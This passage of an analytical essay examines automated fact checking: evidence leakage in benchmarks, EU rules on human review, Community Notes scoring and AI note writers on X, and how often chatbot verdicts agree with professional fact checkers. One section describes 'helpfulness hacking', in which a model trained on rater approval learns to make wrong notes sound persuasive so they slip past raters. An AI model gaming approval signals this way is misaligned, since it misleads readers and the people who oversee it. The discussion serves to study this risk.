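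Tests can also hide the problem of missing counter-evidence, which makes automated systems look better than they are. Researchers often test systems on claims that professionals have already checked, so a web search can find the professionals' verdict. Glockner and colleagues found this kind of leak in 69.7% of 16,244 false claims from MultiFC, a large dataset of published fact checks. They then trained BERT, a 2018 language model, on PolitiFact's claims. It chose the right label for 59.3% of the claims with leaked evidence and 25.9% of those without. The two groups contained different claims, but leaked evidence still made a difference when the researchers tested the model on the same claims with and without it.

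BERT's scores are out of date, and the 26.7% in the table applies to systems that work only from the text of a claim, so it isn't an upper limit for current systems. A language model with web access can open the original post, follow its link to the tax legislation and read it, which supplies the source guarantee. If the post has no link, the model has to guess, and it may attribute a mistake to someone who didn't make it. A fact checker can phone the person and ask. A system could email them, but it would depend on a reply, as the fact checker does.

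The study also covers only claims that two American organisations chose to check, in a language with plentiful sources. It doesn't show how often counter-evidence is missing for the many claims that nobody has checked.

### When a search finds nothing

A checker who finds no evidence for a claim has to decide how much that means. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false. Let *r* be the chance that a search would find confirmation if the claim were true, and assume that it would never find confirmation for a false one. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that the claim is true is

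(1 − r) / (2 − r)

If *r* is 95%, the probability that the claim is true is just under 5%, and a verdict of "false" is reasonable. If *r* is 30%, the probability is still 41%, and the system should abstain. For the claim about sharks, *r* is high, because the news would have reported it if half a million sharks had been killed. For an hour-old rumour about ballots in one county, *r* is low, and it is lower still for software that can't open the county's website.

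Both problems have come up with a bot that writes Community Notes about the 2026 American midterm elections. It looks for posts on which users have requested a note, searches for evidence and uses several language models to draft and check the text. State and local government websites and social platforms frequently block automated retrieval. An election official may explain an incident on Facebook, where anyone with an account can read it, but the bot can't use the explanation until a journalist or fact checker repeats it elsewhere. The bot's builder still approves every draft before it goes to the raters.

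Many election rumours are also about something that has only just happened, such as a video in which a worker seems to do something strange with ballots. Some of these rumours turn out to be true. The bot has nothing to retrieve until somebody who knows the circumstances has investigated and published an answer. Election officials could often provide one, but they are busy on election day. This is one builder's experience and includes no count of how often either problem occurs.

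Research systems run into a related difficulty when they can't find good evidence. *TRUST Agents* (Gaddam, Bulusu Venkata and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker in which separate AI agents extract claims, retrieve passages, compare the two and write a report. In a test on short political statements, poor evidence and frequent refusals to give a verdict lowered its score, and simpler models trained on labelled examples did better. The checker searched a prepared collection of documents, so one with access to the open web might score higher. But the paper's main lesson, that a strong verifier can't make up for missing evidence, would still apply.

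Governments could remove some of these obstacles. Graves called in 2018 for public information in a structured form that automated systems could use, and an election office could let approved bots read its website. In 2020, the American cybersecurity agency CISA ran a Rumor Control page, where it quickly answered viral claims about the election. A page like that raises *r* because answers appear in a known place, but it doesn't help with a rumour that nobody has investigated yet.

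In that case somebody has to find out what happened, but it doesn't have to be the person who approves the verdict. An editor who reads the bot's draft without phoning anyone has no more information about the ballots than the bot, unless she can open pages that it can't. The argument from evidence therefore supports the need for reporters and helpful officials more strongly than the need for a person to approve each verdict. A fully automated system could abstain until one of them has published an answer, but it would then lose its speed on fresh rumours, where speed is most useful.

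### What European law requires

Two EU laws affect whether a person must review an automated verdict, but neither is a general ban on automated fact checking. Article 20 of the 2022 Digital Services Act covers users' complaints about measures a platform has taken, such as removing a post. According to the text on the law firm Hannes Snellman's website, platforms may not decide these complaints "solely on the basis of automated means", and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. If a complaint shows that the measure was unjustified, the platform must reverse it without undue delay.

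The duty binds providers of online platforms, apart from micro and small companies, and applies only once someone complains. Suppose a platform's software labels the minister's post about unemployment false and removes it. Article 20(6) doesn't require a person to have approved the removal, but if the minister complains, qualified staff must supervise the decision on whether to restore the post. A fact-checking organisation that publishes the same verdict on its own website has no duty under this article.

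Under Article 50(4) of the AI Act, a deployer who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on a matter of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* defines deployers as people or organisations that use an AI system in their professional activity. Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* explains that the duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a natural or legal person takes responsibility for it. A service can therefore publish fully automated fact checks in the EU as long as it labels them.

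*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed several of its deadlines, but not the one for deployers' duty of disclosure, which has applied since 2 August 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, the delay to the transparency rules concerns Article 50(2), which requires providers of generative systems to mark their output as artificial. The delay covers only systems that were on the market before 2 August, which have until 2 December to comply.

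The European Commission (2026) issued guidelines on 20 July that cover the exception for human review. According to William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published*, the reviewer has to examine the substance of the text, which includes checking facts, and superficial or automated checks don't count. The public must also be able to identify who holds editorial responsibility. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* notes that the exception lapses if AI makes a material change after the reviewer has signed off. For example, if the statistical office revises its unemployment figures and software rewrites an approved article to match, the publisher has to review the article again or label it.

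Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Transparency as Architecture* that automated fact checking could count as high-risk under the AI Act, particularly around elections, and would then need human oversight. A tool that only advises journalists might be exempt. They found no guidance or case law that settles the question, and the July amendment has since delayed the duties for this class of high-risk system until December 2027. Even then, the law would require people to be able to oversee the system, which they could do without approving every verdict.

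### Who answers for a wrong verdict

The argument from responsibility goes further than these laws do. A false verdict can damage the reputation of a politician, a doctor or a company, none of whom agreed to let software judge them. They can reasonably expect to deal with someone who can explain the verdict, can change it and has something to lose if it was careless. Software can write an explanation, and its owner can allow it to make corrections. But it has nothing to lose, so a person or an organisation has to be responsible for the verdict.

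One reply is that an organisation can take on that responsibility without having a person read each verdict before publication. It can put its name on the service, pay damages, and employ people to hear complaints and correct mistakes. The AI Act partly allows this, since the responsible party under Article 50(4) may be a legal person such as a company, but human review is a separate condition of the exception. Fact checkers already share responsibility for verdicts with their colleagues.

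The weakness of the reply is that an organisation pays only for the mistakes that people claim compensation for. Suppose a service publishes 50 wrong verdicts a day, each doing €100 of harm, and one victim in 50 claims and receives €100 in compensation. The service pays €100 a day for €5,000 of harm, so it has little financial reason to improve. A court would have to award €5,000 for each successful claim to make the service bear the full cost. Someone who reviews drafts before publication can stop errors whose victims would never have complained.

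A reviewer needs time to check each verdict. If she approves 1,000 verdicts in an eight-hour day, she has less than 29 seconds for each, too little to open the sources. Schmitt and colleagues warn that newsrooms under time pressure are prone to relying too much on AI, and that responsibility can become diffuse when an AI-assisted check proves wrong. A named reviewer may then be blamed for verdicts she had no time to judge, and readers may trust those verdicts more because a person approved them. If the system is already accurate, she may also introduce more errors than she corrects.

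This objection applies to hurried approval, and a publisher could address it by giving each reviewer fewer verdicts. If each review took ten minutes, 1,000 verdicts a day would take about 21 full-time reviewers, more than most fact-checking organisations employ. Ten reviewers could check 480 a day. The organisation would have to hold back the other 520 or publish them without approval, so it would make sense to reserve human review for the verdicts that could do the most harm if wrong.

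## The middle position: machines write and people decide

Several thousand volunteers could review 1,000 drafts a day, which ten reviewers could not. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) propose a system on that scale in which language models and people both write notes, all notes enter the same pool, and only people rate them. They argue that trust in Community Notes depends on who rates the notes, not who writes them, so it should survive if models write some of them. They expect models to be good at summarising widely available information quickly, and people to do better on breaking news, niche subjects and posts whose meaning depends on how an audience takes them. Three of the nine authors worked on Community Notes at X, which admitted its first AI writer in September 2025.

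### How ratings decide what appears

Contributors rate a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the software counts as 1, 0.5 and 0. It doesn't simply average these numbers. It fits a model to the ratings of many notes at once, in which the predicted rating of note *n* by user *u* is

r = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

Here μ is how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and iᵤ is how generous this particular rater is. The rater's viewpoint is fᵤ and the note's slant is fₙ, so their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash. The note's helpfulness score is the remaining term, iₙ, which measures its appeal to people whatever their viewpoint. If the score passes a threshold, the note gets helpful status and all users see it.

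The software infers viewpoints only from how people rated earlier notes. On X, the viewpoints it infers mostly match the division between left and right. Meta's version of the system uses the same algorithm, and in March 2026 the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, published an opinion on it called *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*. According to the opinion, the algorithm has no data on anyone's politics, and in some countries it might divide people by their opinion of a football star.

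Consider a note on the minister's post saying that the unemployment rate fell while the number of unemployed people rose. Suppose his supporters have a viewpoint of +1, his opponents have a viewpoint of −1, and both groups give a typical note 0.5. If everyone rates this note helpful, the model fits best with iₙ = 0.5 and fₙ = 0. If all his opponents rate it helpful and all his supporters rate it not helpful, the best fit is iₙ = 0 and fₙ = −0.5, because slant alone explains the ratings. The score stays at 0 even when nine in ten raters are opponents and the average rating is therefore 0.9.

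A note also needs enough ratings. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, explain that the fitting procedure includes a penalty that pulls every note's score towards zero. The penalty is the same for all notes, while the pull of the ratings in the other direction grows with their number. In a simplified version, if *n* ratings are each *d* higher than the rest of the model predicts, the score is

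n · d / (n + λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. With *d* at 0.5 and λ at 10, values chosen only for illustration, a note with 22 ratings scores 0.34 and an equally popular note with 51 ratings scores 0.42. A threshold of 0.4 would hide one and show the other.

In practice, a note needs about ten ratings to be marked helpful and five to be marked not helpful (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*). All other notes stay in "needs more ratings". This category includes notes that hundreds of people have rated without agreeing, so its name is misleading for some of them.

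### Entry checks and quotas for AI writers

Miller and colleagues work for SpaceXAI, the company that runs X, and their paper sets out the rules for AI writers. Anyone with a verified phone number and email address can build an AI writer, as long as the account isn't already a Community Notes contributor. X supplies it with posts that users have flagged by requesting a note or through actions such as asking Grok whether the post is true.

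An AI writer has to pass three automated checks on its 50 most recent notes before raters see any of its work. At least 95% of the notes must have links that open, and at least 98% must pass a classifier for harassment and abuse. The last check uses ClaimOpinion, a small model that predicts whether raters will find a note helpful, based on whether it addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the bottom fifth of notes that reached helpful status, and no more than 30% may score below the bottom twentieth. None of these checks tests whether a note is true, so polite but false notes with working links could pass all three.

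Of the 65 accounts that started this process, 32 published notes for rating. Only five failed the ClaimOpinion check, and the rest either never submitted 50 notes or never used their permission to publish.

Once admitted, a writer gets a daily quota that depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful − not helpful) / (helpful + not helpful + needs more ratings)

An AI writer with 12 helpful notes, 2 not helpful and 86 undecided has a hit rate of 10%, which allows it 50 notes a day. At 20%, it can write 500, the maximum. If raters reject eight of its last ten notes that received a verdict, its limit drops to two a day. These standards are demanding compared with how human notes perform. Of the human notes with a status or at least ten ratings, 10.4% are helpful and 9.0% not helpful, a hit rate of 1.4%. An AI writer with that record could publish about five notes a day.

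The quota also gives AI writers a reason to avoid divisive subjects. The main calculation, which covers 14 days, leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings but includes deadlocked notes, on which many raters failed to agree. A writer with 20 helpful notes and 80 deadlocked ones has a hit rate of 20%. If it then writes 50 accurate notes about contested election claims and they all deadlock, its hit rate falls to 13.3% and its quota falls from 500 to 150.

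### What software removes before people rate

The largest AI writer is SpaceXAI's own, the Community Writer. It uses the same public interface and has the same quotas as outside developers. A model first predicts which posts could earn a helpful note, based on their content, author and how people are responding to them. Two versions of Grok then research each remaining post and draft notes, or draft nothing if the post isn't misleading or they can't find good sources. Other models filter the drafts. One predicts whether raters will find the note helpful, one compares it with recent failures, and one checks screenshots of the post against screenshots of the cited pages.

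In June 2026, this process reduced the largest feed of posts as follows.

| Stage | Posts left |
|---|---|
| Posts in the feed | 682,889 |
| Selected as likely to earn a helpful note | 116,649 |
| Draft written | 76,787 |
| Note submitted for rating | 8,981 |
| Note reached helpful status | 946 |

People therefore decide which drafts appear, but only from those the software keeps. The software discarded the drafts for 88% of the posts that had one, and apart from the screenshot check, its filters mostly estimate whether raters will approve a draft.

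Software intervenes again during rating. Once a note has three ratings, a deletion model checks it every 60 seconds and withdraws the note if it seems unlikely to succeed. The model has to be very confident to withdraw a note with only three or four ratings, but it can still withdraw an accurate note because the first few readers disliked it.

Miller and colleagues report that in June the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those with helpful status, while using 22% of contributors' ratings. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42% had only AI notes and 30% had only human ones. These are X's measurements of its own product, although it publishes the data on notes and ratings. In an outside count, Indicator similarly found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May.

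The company's interpretation of the figures is more doubtful. Miller and colleagues take the 42% as a sign that people saw no need to write an alternative, but some may never have seen the post, and others may have stopped writing notes because a machine had usually written one first. They also report that the daily number of helpful notes grew by 86% in the year after X introduced AI writers, but that growth started from a low base. When X announced the plan, Indicator reported that note writing had fallen to its lowest level since the programme opened to all users.

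### How raters received AI notes

The best outside evidence comes from Li and Bakker, who had both worked on the 2025 proposal. They built their own AI note writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok-4-fast searched the web and X for evidence, then GPT-5-mini decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. The system passed over 29.0% of posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading, and 6.9% because it had too little evidence. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. The notes received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters, who could tell which notes were AI-written because X labelled them.

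Raters of every political leaning preferred the AI notes. On average, 80% of the left-leaning raters who judged an AI note called it helpful, compared with 68% for a human note. The figures were 90% and 77% among centrists, and 73% and 67% among right-leaning raters. However, a smaller share of the AI notes reached helpful status (13.07%, against 18.02% of the human notes), and a smaller share were marked not helpful (1.12% against 4.13%).

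Timing confounds the comparison of how often human and AI notes reach helpful status. People can write a note as soon as they see a post, but X offered posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them. On posts that received both kinds, 66.0% of the human notes came before the AI note. Earlier notes have more time to collect ratings and so receive more of them. The median was 51 ratings for human notes and 22 for AI notes. Because the penalty holds down the scores of notes with few ratings, a late note can stay hidden even if raters like it better than an earlier note that is shown.

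Li and Bakker tried to remove this effect in several ways. When they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18), but the difference in how many reached helpful status could have been due to chance. They also compared AI and human notes written within an hour of each other, though only 11.8% of the AI notes had a human note that close in time. In this comparison, 21.58% of the AI notes and 22.79% of the human notes became visible, a difference that could also have been due to chance. Timing may well explain the AI notes' shortfall, but correcting for it doesn't show that they are more likely to become visible than human notes.

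The preference for AI notes also looks smaller when the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post. The two ratings were equal in 71.0% of these comparisons. The person rated the AI note higher in 15.8% and the human note higher in 13.2%.

Raters can give reasons for their ratings, and these suggest that AI notes did better on sources and tone. Among favourable or mixed ratings, 58.2% of those for AI notes praised the sources, compared with 51.2% of those for human notes. Among unfavourable or mixed ratings, raters called AI notes argumentative or biased less often than human notes (15.4% against 22.3%). They said more often that AI notes weren't needed (36.6% against 25.7%), in many cases because the system had taken a joke or an opinion literally. They marked AI and human notes as incorrect about equally often (24.0% and 22.6%).

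### Helpful notes and accurate notes

Even the "incorrect" tag records what raters believe. A helpfulness rating measures accuracy less directly, because it also reflects whether the note is clear, polite, relevant and worth adding. Miller and colleagues cite Allen and colleagues (2024), who found that 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. That is reassuring about the notes people wrote on a subject with authoritative sources, but the study predates AI writers, so it can't show whether helpful notes would still be accurate when AI writers are optimized for good ratings.

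Li and colleagues recognise this danger, which they call "helpfulness hacking". They propose to train models on the community's feedback by predicting how different kinds of people would rate a draft and rewarding the model for a high expected score. A model trained this way might learn to research more carefully, but it might also learn to sound neutral and well sourced when it is wrong. One of the Community Writer's two versions of Grok was trained in a broadly similar way, on data about what people had found helpful.

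The platform might not notice if an AI writer's wrong notes became more persuasive. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the writer's notes are wrong, and that raters approve 12% of its accurate notes and 3% of its wrong ones. About 2.7% of its visible notes are then wrong. If training makes the wrong notes as persuasive as the accurate ones, raters approve 12% of both, and 10% of its visible notes are wrong. Its overall approval rate also rises from 11.1% to 12%, so it probably earns a larger quota. To find the problem, someone would have to check a sample of visible notes against the evidence.

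### One human verdict on many posts

People can also keep the decision by judging a claim once and letting software apply the verdict wherever the claim reappears. In Meta's fact-checking programme, which still operates in Europe, a partner organisation investigates and rates a post, and Meta's software looks for copies and near-copies to give the same label. If a team can approve 20 verdicts a day and each claim has 50 copies, 1,000 posts a day get a label based on a professional's work.

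X also reuses notes. In 2023, ProPublica and the Tow Center found that some notes on posts about the Israel–Hamas war appeared almost immediately because the same image or video was already in the system, while the typical wait was over five hours. Keith Coleman, who oversees Community Notes, said in 2024 that hundreds of notes had appeared on thousands of posts in a month, according to Engadget's *X's Community Notes feature has one job*.

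With this method, a person approves each verdict but not its use on each post. For example, a photograph of a 2017 flood is misleading in a post that dates it to this week, but not in a post about 2017. If the software matches 98% of 1,000 posts correctly, 20 still get the wrong label. The software also applies a mistaken verdict to every copy, so one error among the day's 20 verdicts mislabels 50 posts. On Meta's platforms, posts rated false can also lose reach and advertising, though the people who posted them can appeal.

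Li and colleagues suggest showing readers that a note was adapted from another post, and letting them vote against the match without voting against the note. They leave open whether software should be allowed to edit a note to fit the new post.

### When raters don't agree

Crowd approval is often slow, and often it never comes. The Oversight Board cites a study of notes proposed on X between January 2021 and January 2025. Of these, 8.3% reached helpful status, after an average delay of 26 hours, and 87.7% stayed undecided. In another study it cites, the average delay was 65.7 hours after the original post. The Board also heard about five accounts that spread false information during the 2024 riots after the Southport attack in Britain. One of the 1,060 posts they shared at the height of the riots received a note.

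On this evidence, the Board seriously doubted whether Community Notes could do much about harmful misinformation, and advised Meta not to introduce it in countries in crisis or protracted conflict. The Board had no mandate to evaluate Meta's programme in the United States, and much of its evidence comes from X before AI writers were introduced there. It also warned that AI writers could make notes more alike and crowd out minority views, among other risks. Meta told the Board that it had no plans to allow AI writers, although people may use AI to help write notes they submit themselves.

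NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, indirectly tested whether AI writers had improved coverage since then. Shortly before the American midterm elections of November 2026, it examined 189 posts on X that repeated claims it had already debunked, and 13 of them carried a note, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026). The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* reports that 93.1% of false claims went unflagged, but that figure is the share of posts without a note. One of those posts had been up for more than seven months.

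We can't tell from NewsGuard's count why the other 176 had no visible note. Perhaps nobody wrote one, or too few people rated it, or the raters disagreed. AI writers could solve only the first problem, and there are signs that it isn't the main one. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that contributors had proposed accurate notes on 209 of 283 misleading posts about American elections, but X didn't display them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Crowd-Sourced Fact Checks on X Failing*.

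In June 2026, Community Notes raters failed to agree on a claim that was easy to check. During the count in the Los Angeles mayoral primary, posts claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, traces the claim to the Associated Press's automated feed, which updated one group of candidates a minute before the group that included Pratt. The county's results showed that he had received 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals, and a federal prosecutor appointed by the Trump administration called the rumour false.

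DiResta, a researcher who studies online rumours, found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes correctly rejected the claim, including 13 written by AI bots, and eight defended it. None of the 60 reached helpful status. Nearly all had plenty of ratings, so the obstacle was disagreement among raters, which blocked the accurate notes as well as the false ones.

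One of the mistaken drafts came from X's own tool for collaborative notes. According to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), a language model drafts a note on a flagged post, and contributors rate it and give feedback. In this case the model confirmed that the screenshot matched what news sites had briefly displayed but didn't check whether Pratt had received no votes. The tool later produced a corrected note, but that didn't appear either.

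### Drafts in public and the shortage of ratings

A crowd can rate a draft only if many people see it, whereas an editor can read it in private. In October 2025 an AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note that wrongly dated a new MSNBC video of a protest in Boston to 2017. Raters never approved the note, but CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that screenshots of it spread and that Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post he later deleted. The bot eventually corrected itself.

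CJR also reports that the raters stopped a note that seemed not to account for Donald Trump's second term and another that called him a private citizen. But a draft that looks like a finished fact check can do harm before raters decide on it, and withdrawing it doesn't remove the screenshots. X could reduce this risk by labeling drafts more conspicuously, though people can crop the label out of a screenshot.

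Volunteers' time is also limited. In June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, too few to reach helpful status however good they were. The largest feed supplied about 24,400 posts a day, so one note on each would need about 244,000 ratings a day to reach that minimum. This is why X filters and deletes so many notes. By X's count, 29% of ratings on Community Writer notes went to notes that reached helpful status, compared with 17% of ratings on notes by the top writers.

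Li and colleagues suggest helping raters with AI, for example by having one model write the case against a note and another write the case for it. This could make each rating quicker and better informed. But raters would then rely on language models to judge notes that language models wrote, and both sets of models might miss the same evidence.

### A factual check or a test of acceptability

Rating is partly a factual check. Contributors can open the sources and reject a note as incorrect, and they stopped the errors about Trump. People with opposing views are also likely to notice different mistakes, so a note that both sides approve has been checked more thoroughly than one approved by only one side. Agreement is a reasonable sign of accuracy when neither side has a stake in the falsehood, as with scams, miracle cures and old videos presented as new.

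When one side wants to believe a claim, the same rule tests whether both sides can accept the note. DiResta suggests that Community Notes may test only whether people who disagree about a claim can agree on a note, not whether the claim is true. A correct note then fails when the side that wants to believe the claim won't admit that the note is correct. False notes also need agreement from both sides, so the rule probably does more to keep wrong notes out than to let correct ones through.

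The crowd may catch a large share of errors (*c* in the earlier example of a reviewer who can only block verdicts), but it also withholds a large share of correct verdicts (*f*). About 87% of Li and Bakker's AI notes never reached helpful status. If most of those notes were accurate, *f* is far above the 5% in that example.

The crowd also doesn't provide the accountability that supporters of editorial approval want. Raters are anonymous, each contributes one rating among dozens, and none answers for the result. The Oversight Board found that users on Meta's platforms cannot appeal a note they think is wrong.

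In its comments to the Board, the European Fact-Checking Standards Network proposed a compromise in which the platform would automatically approve certified fact checkers' notes or give their ratings more weight. In the Los Angeles case, a professional who had read the county's results could then have put a correction on the posts within hours. But Li and colleagues believe people trust the notes because a crowd that includes both sides makes the decision, and under this proposal it no longer would.

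## How accurate automated verdicts are

Whether it is worth requiring an editor or a crowd to approve verdicts depends on how often the system would be wrong without them. Researchers usually estimate this by comparing automated verdicts with those of professional fact checkers. But professionals often disagree with each other, so a verdict that differs from a fact checker's isn't necessarily wrong.

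### What agreement with fact checkers measures

Suppose two fact checkers can answer only "true" or "false", each is right 72% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right (0.72 × 0.72 = 51.8%) or both are wrong (0.28 × 0.28 = 7.8%), which is about 60% of the time. A perfect machine would agree with each checker only 72% of the time, because it would disagree with every mistake. Treating that 72% as the machine's accuracy would wrongly count more than a quarter of its verdicts as errors.

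More generally, if a machine is right with probability *m* and a fact checker with probability *p*, they agree with probability

mp + (1 − m)(1 − p)

With *p* at 72%, the agreement rate is 0.28 + 0.44*m*. A machine that guesses at random therefore agrees with the fact checker 50% of the time, and a perfect machine agrees only 72% of the time. Small differences in agreement can reflect large differences in accuracy, since a machine that is 10 points more accurate than another has an agreement rate only 4.4 points higher. A panel of three such fact checkers is a better standard because its majority verdict would be right about 81% of the time.

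The formula doesn't hold when the machine and the fact checker make the same mistakes. A machine that finds her published article and copies the verdict agrees with her every time but is right only 72% of the time. Both may also rely on the same mistaken news report. In this example, an agreement rate above 72% would be a sign of shared mistakes.

Two fact checkers who read the minister's claim differently can reach opposite verdicts from the same table without either making a mistake. Verdicts in the middle of a scale, such as "mixed", also cause disagreement. In *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), two people sorted 100 of Grok's replies into true, false, mixed and declined. They agreed on 84% of all the replies, but on 99% of the 72 that both had classed as either true or false. They only had to identify the verdict Grok had given, which is easier than deciding whether it was right.

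The rate at which a machine agrees with fact checkers is most useful when compared with the rate at which they agree with each other. If the two rates are similar, replacing one fact checker with the machine would leave the amount of disagreement about the same, but it could change which claims get the wrong verdict and how much harm those verdicts do.

### Grok and Perplexity against professionals

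*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) compares the chatbots Grok and Perplexity with professional fact checkers. The figures have changed between versions of the paper. According to Wack and Warren, the latest version counts 1,555,275 English-language requests between February and September 2025. The researchers hired three professional fact checkers to rate 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

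These rates are good evidence that Grok-3 was in the same range as individual professionals on these posts, but weak evidence about how often either was right. If verdicts were only true or false and mistakes were independent, the rates would mean that the fact checkers were right about 72% of the time and Grok-3 about 68%. But the chatbots' ratings include intermediate ones, and Grok may well have read the same articles as the fact checkers, which could lead both to make the same mistakes. With 188 posts, chance alone could also move an agreement rate by up to about seven points in either direction.

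The earlier version of the paper, which Rand circulated in February 2026, was less favourable to the chatbots. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's replies on X agreed with fact checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Under the same two assumptions, the fact checkers would be right about 76% of the time, Perplexity 65% and Grok 59%. Versions of Grok accessed through its API did better, with agreement rates that did not differ significantly from the fact checkers'. The gap may have narrowed in the later version of the paper because the sample grew, or because the later figure describes a different version of Grok. A service that wants to publish automated verdicts would have to test the exact product it uses, since a good result for the underlying model may not carry over.

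In the February version, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one rated the post true and the other false. Wack and Warren later had Perplexity's search model judge a sample of posts that Grok had rated in January or February 2026. Where Perplexity reached a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. These rates are much higher partly because they exclude Grok's "mixed" verdicts and the claims Perplexity couldn't resolve. Both chatbots also search the web, so they can agree because they found the same mistaken page.

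In a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact checks by the chatbots improved the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact checks had in other studies. Participants' responses differed by party when they knew Grok had written the fact check, but not when they knew Perplexity had. People who asked Grok for fact checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who asked Perplexity were much more likely to be Democrats.

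A persuasive verdict does harm when it is wrong. In an experiment reported in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), a language model correctly identified 90% of false headlines, but its fact checks didn't make participants significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones. When the model labelled a true headline false, participants believed it less, and when it was unsure about a false headline, they believed it more. That model is long out of date, but the experiment shows why a high success rate on false claims isn't enough.

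### Six thousand claims from PolitiFact

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these tests of language models against professional verdicts. It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims from PolitiFact's archive. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "true" to "pants on fire", or say that they didn't have enough information.

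The researchers scored them by macro F1, which prevents a system from doing well just by favouring the most common label. For each label, precision (*P*) is the share of the system's uses of that label that are correct, and recall (*R*) is the share of claims deserving the label that receive it. F1 combines the two as

2PR / (P + R)

and is low if either is low. Macro F1 is the average across labels, with each label counting equally. Suppose 90 of 100 claims are false and a system labels all 100 false. It is right 90% of the time, but its F1 is 0.95 for false claims and 0 for true ones, so its macro F1 is only 0.47.

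Without search or other help, standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. These scores make the models look worse than they are, because rating a "mostly true" claim "true" counts as an error just as rating it "pants on fire" does. Models that reason at length before answering did little better, and those that improved on standard models gained 0.06 on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and its smaller version's by 0.35, but Google's Gemini models did worse with search and hardly ever cited a source. DeVerna and colleagues call the overall gain from search moderate.

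The models did best when given summaries of PolitiFact's articles. Macro F1 rose by 233% on average, and GPT-4o reached 0.90. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the six retrieved for 98% of claims, so the models mostly had to match the claim to its summary and repeat the rating. Some of the gain from web search probably also came from PolitiFact's verdicts, since the two GPT models with search linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim they were checking in 44% to 46% of cases.

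DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited mainly by poor access to the right information, and use it well when they have it. The results support this for claims that fact checkers have already covered, but nobody has yet written a summary for a new claim. The study didn't test breaking news, and all 15 models date from 2024 or early 2025, so its scores without summaries are weak evidence of how the best systems of 2026 perform.

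### Newer models and true claims

In a test of more recent models from October 2026, *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) asked seven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, whether 800 PolitiFact claims were true or false. They excluded claims rated in the middle of PolitiFact's scale. They mainly wanted to know whether models doubt a claim more when the person posting it has a lower-status job, and none of the seven did. They also measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates on true claims and on false claims, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score.

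The models scored between 0.62 and 0.79, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest. These figures probably understate what the models can do, because the prompts contained no evidence and the researchers turned reasoning off or set it low. But the claims came from a dataset first published in 2017, so the models' training data may have included PolitiFact's verdicts.

The two weakest models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled 68% to 70% of the true claims as false. These errors matter more when a larger share of the claims a service checks are true. Wack and Warren cite figures showing that 11% of PolitiFact's verdicts are "true" or "mostly true", whereas Grok judged 51.4% of the posts that users questioned to be true, excluding those without a clear verdict. Grok's mistakes affect the second figure, but the difference is large enough to matter.

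A hypothetical system that correctly judges 31% of true claims and 93% of false ones would have a balanced accuracy of 0.62, the same as GPT-5.4 mini's. The table shows how it would do on two sets of claims, assuming for simplicity that every claim is either true or false.

| | 11% of claims true | 51.4% of claims true |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 86% | 61% |
| "False" verdicts that are wrong | 8% | 44% |
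| Correct verdicts if everything is labelled false | 89% | 49% |

On the first set, the system's verdicts look nearly good enough to publish, although labelling every claim false would do better. On the second, almost half of its "false" verdicts would wrongly accuse someone of a falsehood. Fact checkers choose mostly doubtful claims, so a test built from their archives can badly overstate how well a system would do on whatever users ask about. The overstatement would be much smaller for a system that is equally accurate on true and false claims.

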